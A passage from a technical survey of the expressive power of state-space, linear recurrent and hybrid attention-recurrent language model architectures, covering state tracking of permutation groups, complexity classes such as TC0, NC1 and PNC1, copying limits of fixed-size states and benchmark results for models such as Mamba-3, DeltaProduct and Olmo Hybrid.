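*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models with fixed-width arithmetic recognise only regular languages, while unbounded precision lets them recognise some non-regular languages that require counting. The fixed-width limit holds because a state with a fixed total number of bits has finitely many values, so the model is a finite automaton.

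### Rotations and the number of layers

Complex-valued, token-dependent transitions remove the obstacle to parity while keeping the matrices diagonal. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, determined which groups such models can track. At finite precision, one layer can track a group if and only if the group is commutative. A model with k layers can track a group if and only if the group can be broken down in k steps, each contributing a commutative group.

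S3, the group for three cups, breaks down in two steps, so it needs two layers. The first layer makes a half turn for each flip of the row. The second makes a third of a turn for each rotation, in a direction that depends on the first layer's state. S4 breaks down in three steps, through the chain of sizes 24, 12, 4 and 1. S5 cannot be broken down this way, so no number of diagonal layers is enough. Within its finite-precision setting, this result rules out tracking five cups, and it does not assume TC0 ≠ NC1.

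The proof for one layer considers a single entry of the state. An entry that shrinks at some input loses information, and one that grows or drifts eventually exceeds any finite range, so the only useful entries rotate around a centre. If two inputs rotated the same entry around different centres, some sequence of them would push it further and further away. All the rotations of an entry must therefore share one centre, which means that they commute.

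Trained models fell well short of these limits. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 60 elements and counted a model as successful if its accuracy stayed above 90% at length 100 or more. Mamba failed on every group, including parity. A one-layer model with complex transitions succeeded on all six commutative groups. The two-layer version can express solutions for S3 and A4 but failed to learn either. When training started close to the known solution for S3, the model learned it and generalised to lists at least four times as long as those in training.

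No architecture passed the test for A5, not even an ordinary recurrent network, which can express the solution.

### What Mamba-3 changes

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) brought rotations into a design meant for language modelling. It groups the entries of the state into pairs. At each token, the layer shrinks every pair and rotates it by an angle computed from the token. To track parity, the layer can rotate a pair by 180 degrees for a 1 and leave it unrotated for a 0.

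Lahoti and colleagues trained several versions on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The scores below are percentages, scaled so that random guessing gives roughly zero.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with rotations that ignore the token | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
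| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |

The third row supports the theory that rotation alone isn't enough and that the angle must depend on the token.

Mamba-3 nevertheless stays inside TC0. Rotations of a plane commute, and their product is a single rotation by the sum of their angles. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the long products by adding the angles and multiplying the shrinking factors. Mamba-3's other changes affect how inputs enter the state but do not change the transition matrices. One mixes in the previous token's input, and an optional one feeds several inputs into the state at once. Lahoti and colleagues say the improvement in state tracking mainly concerns solvable groups, within TC0.

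On ordinary text, the difference in loss was small. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. The transformer scored 10.51, Mamba-2 10.47 and the standard version of Mamba-3 10.35. The transformer's loss was therefore about 3.4 bits per token, and Mamba-3's was about 0.02 bits lower. Models with similar average losses can thus differ greatly in what they can compute.

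### How much a fixed state can hold

For the cups, the network has to remember very little, since 120 arrangements fit in seven bits. Copying a text, by contrast, requires almost no computation, but the whole text has to be available when the copying starts.

Suppose a recurrent model reads n tokens from a vocabulary of D words and must then reproduce them. Its only record of the text is its state. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and each value leads to one output, so the model can reproduce at most 2ᵇ of the Dⁿ possible texts. If n log₂ D is greater than b, it fails on some of them. For random texts, the probability of success is at most 2ᵇ/Dⁿ.

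*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound and gives the example of a state with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 of them. For 2,060 random tokens, the probability of a perfect copy is below 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

The bound applies to every recurrent model with a fixed-size state, regardless of its transition matrices or how many operations it performs per token. It disappears if the state grows in proportion to the text, but a wider Mamba is still in TC0.

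A transformer avoids this limit because it stores vectors for every token it has read. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to copy very long random strings. At each step, the transformer finds where the last few tokens of its output appear in the original string, then outputs the token that follows them. This works unless the same short sequence occurs twice in the string. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that some five-letter sequence repeats is below 1%.

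Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer, whose position encoding was suited to looking up short sequences, was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Its accuracy dropped when the strings contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which suggests that it used the lookup method from the proof.

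The order of the input also mattered. In one task, the models had to find a given short sequence in a longer string and output what came next. If the short sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. If it came first, Mamba had perfect accuracy, because it only had to store the short sequence and check for a match.

Pretrained models showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia transformers trained on the same text, in sizes from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models read a list of names and phone numbers and had to give the number for one name. When the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba, although Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

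The counting bound probably doesn't explain these failures, since Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models have enough bits to store the context. The models apparently hadn't learned to use their memory that efficiently.

Mamba-3 didn't close this gap. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, its standard version came close to the transformer on trivia questions (64.5 versus 67.5) but scored much lower on two tests that require extracting facts from documents (28.5 versus 48.9, and 23.4 versus 58.4). Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use such layers mainly in combination with attention.

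## Recurrent models with richer transitions

Mamba can't compute parity at finite precision because every entry of its transition matrix lies between 0 and 1. Allowing entries as low as −1 removes this obstacle without adding computation. If the transition matrix can also exchange entries of the state, a linear recurrent model can track five cups as they are shuffled, which no TC0 circuit family can do unless TC0 equals NC1.

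### Negative eigenvalues

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a parity recurrence whose state is a single number. The state starts at 0. A 0 in the input leaves it alone, and a 1 applies

hₜ = −hₜ₋₁ + 1,

so the state switches between 0 and 1 for as long as the input lasts.

For larger matrices, the eigenvalues matter more than the entries. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales an eigenvector, which is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Grazzi and colleagues extend Sarrof and colleagues' argument for diagonal matrices to prove that a finite-precision linear recurrent model with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

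A negative eigenvalue isn't enough to count modulo three, because repeatedly multiplying by a real number can make the state alternate between two values but not cycle through three. Grazzi and colleagues show that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires a complex eigenvalue, either in one of the transition matrices or in a product of several. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, whereas products of reflections can have complex ones because two reflections make a rotation.

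### One swap per token

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent model whose state is a matrix H. For each token, it computes a key k of length 1, a value v and a number β, and then updates the state:

Hₜ = (I − βkkᵀ)Hₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ.

The rule comes from associative memory. With β = 1, the layer replaces the value H held under the key k with v. The transition matrix I − βkkᵀ leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged and multiplies k itself by 1 − β. In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and colleagues double β's range, which lets 1 − β fall to −1, where the matrix is a reflection.

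A reflection can swap two cups. Take a state h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅), β = 2 and the key k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. Then

kᵀh = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

2k(kᵀh) = (h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁, 0, 0, 0)

h − 2k(kᵀh) = (h₂, h₁, h₃, h₄, h₅).

The first two entries have swapped places. With β = 1, both would have become (h₁ + h₂)/2, and it would be impossible to tell from them which of the two positions held the cup. The layer can track all five cups if H has one column per cup and v = 0, so that nothing new is written.

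One DeltaNet layer can therefore track the cups through a list of swaps of any length. The problem is still NC1-complete when restricted to swaps. The proof that places Mamba in TC0 doesn't apply to DeltaNet, because a product of reflections that don't commute can't be split into separate products of ordinary numbers.

Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of Mamba and DeltaNet on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on 40 to 256 tokens. The scores are percentages from the best of three runs, scaled so that random guessing gives zero. For comparison, the last row gives results for sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network.

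| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 100 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 100 | 97.1 | 26.0 |
| sLSTM | – | 100 | 78.7 | 17.8 |

With negative entries in its transition matrix, Mamba learned parity but little modular arithmetic, as the theorem about complex eigenvalues would suggest. The scores for sLSTM may be too low, because Grazzi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the score of 100 that its developers had reported for arithmetic without brackets.

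On lists of swaps from S5, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully from sequences of 32 swaps. Five layers with the original range generalised only slightly beyond that length. When each token could be any permutation in S5, every model's accuracy on complete sequences fell to zero before length 30.

### Up to four swaps per token

The five-cycle that turns the row A B C D E into E A B C D shows why arbitrary permutations are harder. Four swaps of adjacent entries produce it, giving in turn A B C E D, A B E C D, A E B C D and E A B C D. No product of fewer than four DeltaNet factors can do this on a state with five entries. A product of m factors leaves unchanged every vector perpendicular to all m keys, and these vectors form a space of at least 5 − m dimensions. The five-cycle leaves unchanged only vectors whose five entries are equal, which form a one-dimensional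 space, so m must be at least four.

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore let the layer apply several factors per token. For each token it computes several keys, values and βs and performs the DeltaNet update once with each. The transition matrix is then

(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)⋯(I − βₘkₘkₘᵀ),

where m is a design choice. The layer can skip a factor by setting its β to zero. No factor can lengthen a vector, so neither can the product, which keeps the state from blowing up on long texts. The price is a recurrence m times as long, with computing time in proportion.

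Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on lists of up to 128 permutations and tested them on up to 512. The models needed two factors to be reliably accurate beyond the training length on S3 and four on S5, as the theory predicts. They needed only two on S4 and A5, although permutations can take up to three swaps in S4 and four in A5. Both of these groups can also be represented as rotations of a three-dimensional solid, and any such rotation is a product of two reflections. The model trained on S4 seems to have learned this representation. In one attention-like head, both βs were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys.

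Adding layers worked less well than adding factors. A two-layer DeltaNet did badly on the group S3, even though Siems and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, and five layers were not enough for S4. Another option is to spread each permutation over several tokens. In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, a five-layer DeltaNet given four tokens per permutation generalised from 64 tokens to about 200, or 50 permutations.

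These changes matter less on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text. The wider range slightly worsened validation perplexity but improved perplexity on code and mathematics. Siems and colleagues found that DeltaProduct had a modest advantage over DeltaNet at equal parameter counts, and a larger one on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training. With three factors, its perplexity hardly worsened up to 16,384 tokens. They suspect this is because the model forgets faster. DeltaNet needs 128 tokens to clear a state with 128 rows, while DeltaProduct with three factors needs about 43.

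### Updates that merge states

Permutations are reversible, but a general finite automaton can also send two states to the same one, as a memory cell does when it overwrites its contents. RWKV-7, a recurrent language model from 2025, has a transition matrix suited to both kinds of update. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, write it as

diag(w) − λκ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ,

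where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and all the quantities depend on the token. The diagonal part diag(w) makes old information fade at a separate rate for each entry. The second part resembles DeltaNet's, except that the vector a makes it asymmetric.

With two entries, take w = (1, 1), λ = 2 and κ = (1, −1)/√2. If a = (1, 1), the matrix is the swap from before. If a = (1, 0), the matrix turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₁ + h₂), which puts the automaton in the second state regardless of its previous state. Every update of a finite automaton is a composition of swaps and merges like these, which makes it plausible that RWKV-7 can recognise all regular languages, as its developers claim. However, one update may require many swaps and merges, and a single layer applies only one such matrix per token.

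Grazzi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for products of DeltaNet factors, using the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. Each layer runs one automaton of the cascade. For an automaton with |Q| states, the construction may need 2^|Q| layers and up to |Q| factors per token, though the number of layers doesn't depend on input length. They conjecture that a better decomposition would make the number of layers at most linear in |Q|.

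### The upper bound for linear recurrence

Richer matrices take linear recurrent models beyond TC0, if TC0 ≠ NC1, but linearity still limits them. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) describes the linear recurrence hₜ = Mₜhₜ₋₁ as a weighted automaton. Each entry of Mₜ is the weight of a move from one state to another. A path's weight is the product of its moves' weights, and each entry of hₜ is the total weight of all paths that end in the corresponding state. For the cups, every weight is 0 or 1 and only one path has non-zero weight. In general, the entries can become very large. The thousandth power of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, has entries with 209 digits.

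Complexity theorists model this kind of computation with arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract or multiply integers. PNC1 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits solve with polynomial size and logarithmic depth. The answer is yes if the circuit's output is positive. A typical complete problem is to multiply a list of small integer matrices and test whether a given entry of the product is positive.

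A circuit can multiply the transition matrices pairwise in a binary tree. Each matrix product takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so the whole computation has logarithmic depth. Merrill and colleagues use this to prove that every linear recurrent model is in PNC1, even if its transition matrices have no special structure. They also prove that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve PNC1-complete problems, so allowing these two models unrestricted matrices would not move them to a higher complexity class.

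PNC1 contains NC1, and nobody has proved that it is larger. In practice, problems in the two classes take almost the same time on parallel hardware. Boolean circuits can simulate PNC1 at depth log n × log* n, where log* n is the number of times one must apply the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate the extra factor at about three.

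A model can use all of this class only if the numbers in its state can grow. If the state has a fixed total number of bits, any recurrent model, linear or not, is a finite automaton and so stays within NC1.

Training still takes a lot of computation at logarithmic depth. Combining updates in a tree requires multiplying whole transition matrices, and products of DeltaNet's simple factors soon become full matrices. Mohri notes that the number of operations per product grows with the cube of the state size. For 128 dimensions, the standard method takes about two million multiplications, whereas applying one reflection directly to a vector takes about 256. Mohri keeps the state to between 4 and 32 dimensions for this reason. Other implementations process the text in chunks and pass the state from one chunk to the next.

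### Nonlinear recurrence and its cost

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function inside the recurrence, for example hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ). Merrill and colleagues prove that nonlinear recurrent networks with log precision can solve problems that are complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With polynomial precision, they can solve P-complete problems. If PNC1 is smaller than L and P, as theorists believe, no linear recurrent model can match these nonlinear networks.

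Trained models followed this ordering in two tests by Merrill and colleagues. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well on an L-complete version of the problem of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Those networks and models like DeltaNet learned to multiply lists of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not.

The extra power makes training harder to parallelize. Two tanh updates don't reduce to a single short update the way two linear updates do, so the computer must process the tokens in order. At log precision, circuits can still simulate the network in depth proportional to (log n)². For 64,000 to a million tokens, that is 256 to 400 levels instead of 16 to 20.

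Another approach treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations and solves it by repeated approximation. According to *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), this takes a lot of memory and an unpredictable number of iterations. One version saves memory by making the transition matrix diagonal, but it loses much of the expressive power that motivated using a nonlinear network.

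Mishra and colleagues instead accept the sequential computation and try to get more out of it. They argue that earlier nonlinear networks were poor language models mainly because their states were too small. In M²RNN, the state is a matrix, as in DeltaNet:

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ.

The gate fₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep. It depends only on the token, so the computer can calculate all the gates in advance.

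In a network with 410 million parameters, this design increased the state from 1,360 numbers to 86,016. With a forget gate in both versions, Wikitext perplexity fell from 26.95 to 22.97. In networks with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.1 billion are active for each token, M²RNN scored 13.80. Mamba-2 scored 13.73, Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with a forget gate) 13.89, a GRU (an older nonlinear network) 14.80, and a transformer 14.94. M²RNN thus closes most of the gap between older nonlinear networks and linear models, but its extra expressive power gives it no clear advantage over linear models on ordinary text.

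The models differed more clearly in state tracking. Mishra and colleagues trained four models on the word problem of S3, using lists of 128 permutations. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task, although it could use negative eigenvalues. Gated DeltaProduct with two factors was nearly perfect on lists of up to 256 permutations, but its accuracy declined on longer ones. M²RNN and the GRU maintained at least 99.5% accuracy on lists of up to 512. Because the word problem of S3 is in TC0, this experiment is evidence about generalisation to longer lists, not about the complexity classes.

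M²RNN's training speed fell by two thirds as the context grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend using only a few such layers in a network made mostly of faster ones. In a 40-layer network of Mamba-2 and attention layers, replacing even one layer with M²RNN reduced training speed by about 1% at 4,000 tokens and 26% at 128,000. At the longer length, eight groups of processors shared each text, and each group had to wait for the state from the one before. This was a worst case, because the processors had no other batches to work on while they waited.

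### Errors that a linear update cannot remove

DeltaProduct stops working at 300 permutations, even though it can represent a solution for every length. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) attribute this to small errors that a linear recurrence can't correct. Their argument covers every affine recurrence, meaning one that multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector, neither of which depends on that state. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba are all affine.

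Consider a list of updates that returns every arrangement to where it started, such as the same swap twice. Let c be the vector that represents one arrangement and c′ the vector for another. Over the whole list, the layer computes h → Ah + b for some A and b. An exact tracker must return both vectors to themselves, so Ac + b = c and Ac′ + b = c′. Subtracting gives

A(c − c′) = c − c′.

A therefore leaves unchanged every direction that separates one arrangement from another. If the state has drifted from c towards c′, the error is the same size after the list as before. In the parity recurrence, for instance, a state of 0.1 becomes 0.9 and then 0.1 again. The nonlinear functions after the layer may round its output, but they don't change the state it carries forward.

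A nonlinear recurrence can pull the state back toward a fixed point. Applying h → tanh(2h) repeatedly to 0.8 gives 0.922, 0.951 and 0.956, approaching a fixed point at about 0.958. Starting values below zero approach −0.958 instead, so the two states remain distinct while errors around each shrink.

A trained affine model also makes a small new error at each step, and these errors add up. If they tend in one direction, Chung and colleagues estimate that tracking becomes unreliable after about

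T ≈ M / (2 × average drift)

returns, where M is the distance between the closest two states. With states 1 apart and a drift of 0.001 per return, that is 500 returns.

To test this, they trained models on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence length at which the best run, with either one or two layers, reached at least 90% accuracy. The token-gated network is affine because its gates depend only on the current token.

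| Model | Recurrence | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba with negative entries | Affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
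| State-gated network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both nonlinear networks reached length 1,000 with every random seed. Parity is a weak test because an error changes sign at each step but doesn't grow, and the two states are separated by a wide margin. The second row shows that a model can succeed on long inputs without a solution that works at every length. Mamba with negative entries added modulo 6 up to length 200, although Grazzi and colleagues proved that real diagonal matrices can't do this at every length.

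The main exception is the token-gated network, which reached 1,000 on S3 with two layers but averaged only 467 over three seeds (standard deviation 462). When Chung and colleagues added noise to the state of the one-layer version, the noise grew by a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹ by step 500. The distances between states also grew, which kept the states readable for a while. In the nonlinear networks, the same noise shrank by several orders of magnitude.

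Chung and colleagues also measured how widely the vectors for each arrangement were scattered, relative to the distance between arrangements. Across the S3 runs, the step at which this ratio passed one half had a correlation of 0.87, on logarithmic scales, with the length at which the model failed. This supports their account of how trained models fail. But the theorem concerns exact trackers, and the drift in the formula can't be calculated from a trained model's weights. The largest groups tested had twelve elements, so the tests didn't include S5.

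Rounding alone can produce this kind of failure in DeltaNet. In bfloat16, the nearest number to 1/√2 is 0.70703125, so a key stored in that format is slightly too short. The resulting matrix moves 99.979% of each entry to the other position and leaves 0.021% in place, as if one swap in about 4,700 failed. After several thousand swaps, the state no longer records which cup is where, even though the model has learned the right rule.

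With more precision, a model can run for more steps before accumulated rounding error becomes a problem. If the transition matrices never lengthen a vector and each step adds a rounding error of at most 2⁻ᵖ, the total error after n steps is at most n × 2⁻ᵖ. Keeping it below one half takes a little over log₂ n bits, or about 21 bits for a million tokens. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant bits. Accumulated rounding error therefore does not contradict the proofs that DeltaNet can track five cups, provided precision may grow with log n. Extra precision does not correct errors in the learned weights, however.

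## Models that combine attention with recurrence: Olmo Hybrid

DeltaNet can track the five cups, but its memory has a fixed size. A transformer can look up any earlier token, but it can't track the cups if TC0 ≠ NC1. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters to test whether greater expressive power helps a model learn from ordinary text. The hybrid learned faster than a similar transformer, but their smaller experiments suggest that state tracking may not be the reason.

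### The two models

Olmo Hybrid repeats a block of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, so they can carry out swaps.

The comparison model is Olmo 3 7B, a transformer also from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In three of every four of its layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these layers with recurrent ones. On a text of 32,000 tokens, an attention layer without memory-saving changes stores 512 MiB of keys and values, while a recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB.

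Merrill and colleagues removed two of the 32 heads per layer to keep the models close in size (7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters) and training speed. However, according to the model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the hybrid also had an improved data mix and a different learning-rate schedule.

### Three short programs

Merrill and colleagues explain the theory with three kinds of program. The first is the cups problem written as code. Five variables hold different numbers, many lines swap their values, and the model must predict the final value of one variable. The second defines a long list of bits, and the model must predict the bit at a given position, which requires only recall.

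The third program, a task called state-based recall, combines the two. Five variables hold positions in the list of bits, a series of swaps exchanges their values, and the model must predict bits[a]. Suppose the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and positions count from 0. If a = 0 and b = 1, then bits[a] is 0 before a and b swap and 1 afterward.

A hybrid can solve this with either type of layer first. Its recurrent layers can track the swaps, and then an attention layer can look up the bit at a's final position. Or attention can fetch the five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then apply the swaps to those bits.

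Neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent model can solve the task at every length. The limit on transformers assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1. The limit on recurrent models with log precision requires no conjecture, because their state is too small to hold the list. Both limits follow directly from the limits on the two simpler programs. The new part of the theorem is that a hybrid can pass the result of one skill to the other.

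With polynomially many blank tokens after the input, hybrids can solve every problem in uniform NC1. In the proof, attention layers write the list of permutations from Barrington's rewriting into the blank positions, and recurrent layers multiply them. Transformers with the same padding stay within TC0, so under the conjecture they can't evaluate all Boolean formulas.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a separation between hybrid and pure models on a simpler task, without relying on a conjecture. The model reads n bits and then a position, and must output the bit at that position, flipped if the whole string has odd parity. A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can do this at constant precision with width proportional to log n. A pure attention model of fixed depth and similar width must write polynomially many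 intermediate tokens, because AC0 circuits can't compute parity. A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs at least n − 1 bits of state, however many tokens it writes.

### Learning the programs

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer models on all three programs. The hybrid had three recurrent layers and one attention layer. For the programs with swaps, they inserted lines that reveal some variables' values along the way, following a method from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026). These models trained on up to 64 updates. The table gives the best run's accuracy, in per cent, at the hardest setting. Guessing gives about 20% on the first task and 50% on the others.

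| Model | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | State-based recall, 128 updates and bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.0 | 96.5 | 54.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | 22.3 | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |

The pattern matches the theory, but the theory doesn't explain all the failures. The transformer got only 28% right with eight updates. A tree can combine eight updates in three layers, so a four-layer transformer probably has enough depth for a solution that training didn't find. The recurrent model's state contains thousands of numbers, ample room for 128 bits. These differences come from what the models learned, and they appear well before the proved limits apply.

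Siems and colleagues also found that transformers fail on such programs while suitable linear recurrent models succeed. But the linear models could do worse than nonlinear ones when the text showed only part of each update.

### Results at seven billion parameters

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. Olmo Hybrid's final validation loss was 2.14 nats per token and Olmo 3's was 2.17, a difference of about 0.04 bits.

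The next table shows average benchmark scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on more selective data.

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
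| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid led on all five after mid-training. But the gains don't closely follow the theory. The theory's main examples come from code, and the hybrid was worse at code after pretraining and only slightly better later.

On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. Another method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. Part of this advantage may come from the recurrent layers, which can carry information further than the 4,096-token window. At 4,000 tokens, where the window hardly matters, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 and the hybrid scored 92.8.

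Fine-tuning gave mixed results. After training on long reasoning traces, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest (66.2 against 69.6). Merrill and colleagues used a recipe developed for Olmo 3, which may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply under some software settings, apparently because rounding errors built up in its recurrent state.

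### Fitting the scaling laws

A single pair of large models can't separate the effect of architecture from the other differences. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. Five measurements per model gave 35 losses for each architecture. To these they fitted

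L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

When all five constants were fitted freely, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the architectures by any one constant. Merrill and colleagues then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and got B = 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Because the exponent is small, this difference in B implies a larger difference in the number of tokens needed. If E and A were equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss as the hybrid.

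But E was slightly higher for the hybrid, at 1.597 against 1.569 for the transformer. This fit predicts a loss of about 2.21 for both 7B models, given their size and training data, so the lower B doesn't account for the hybrid's lead at that scale. The fit with free exponents does predict a lead, with a loss of 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.16 for the transformer.

The projected token savings come from the free fit. To reach a loss of 2.474, a transformer would need 1.32 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.68 times as many at 7 billion and 1.89 times as many at 70 billion. The intervals are wide. At 7 billion, for example, the interval runs from 0.91 to 3.47. Merrill and colleagues list six sizes, and only at 3 billion does the interval exclude a ratio of 1, meaning no savings.

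The evidence is stronger within the range of the experiments. At a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, the predicted loss is 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.10 for the difference. Hybrids of this size therefore learn more efficiently than transformers, but the fits provide no evidence that their loss would also be lower with unlimited parameters and data.

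### Why expressive power might help on ordinary text

Predicting web text rarely requires computing the product of a hundred permutations. To explain why expressive power could still matter, Merrill and colleagues extend a 2023 theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues. In that theory, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, and each token depends on one of them. A network learns a task after seeing it T times. Task frequencies follow a power law, so the loss falls smoothly as the network learns rarer tasks.

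Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can't express some fraction ε of the tasks. A network can still approximate such a task with a large lookup table for the common cases, but this may take more examples, take more parameters or leave a higher loss. If the only cost is a larger number of examples, T′, then E, A and the exponents stay the same, and

B is proportional to (1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β.

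Merrill and colleagues think this version fits their scaling results best. It is also consistent with the finding by Ebrahimi and colleagues that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, which takes more data.

Suppose the hybrid can express every task and the transformer can't express 10% of them. Under the formula, each inexpressible task must then take about 47 times as many examples as an expressible one to produce the fitted difference in B. If the share is only 1%, the factor is about 180,000. Merrill and colleagues warn against relying on the model's exact numbers, but the calculation suggests that a few rare hard tasks can't explain the gain. This problem doesn't arise in the model, which treats common tasks as just as likely to be inexpressible as rare ones, but that assumption is doubtful for ordinary text.

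Merrill and colleagues also suggest that efficient solutions to hard tasks leave more parameters for other tasks. This could explain better scores on exams that involve no state tracking. But the explanation works only if hard tasks take extra parameters, and in the version that best fits their data, hard tasks don't.

### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a model to measure that part's effect. The table gives the average loss on benchmark answers in bits per byte, so lower is better. The last column gives the actual parameter count of each model in the 1B group, excluding input embeddings.

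| Model | 370M | 760M | 1B | Parameters in the 1B group (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 | 1.28 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 1.42 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 1.55 |
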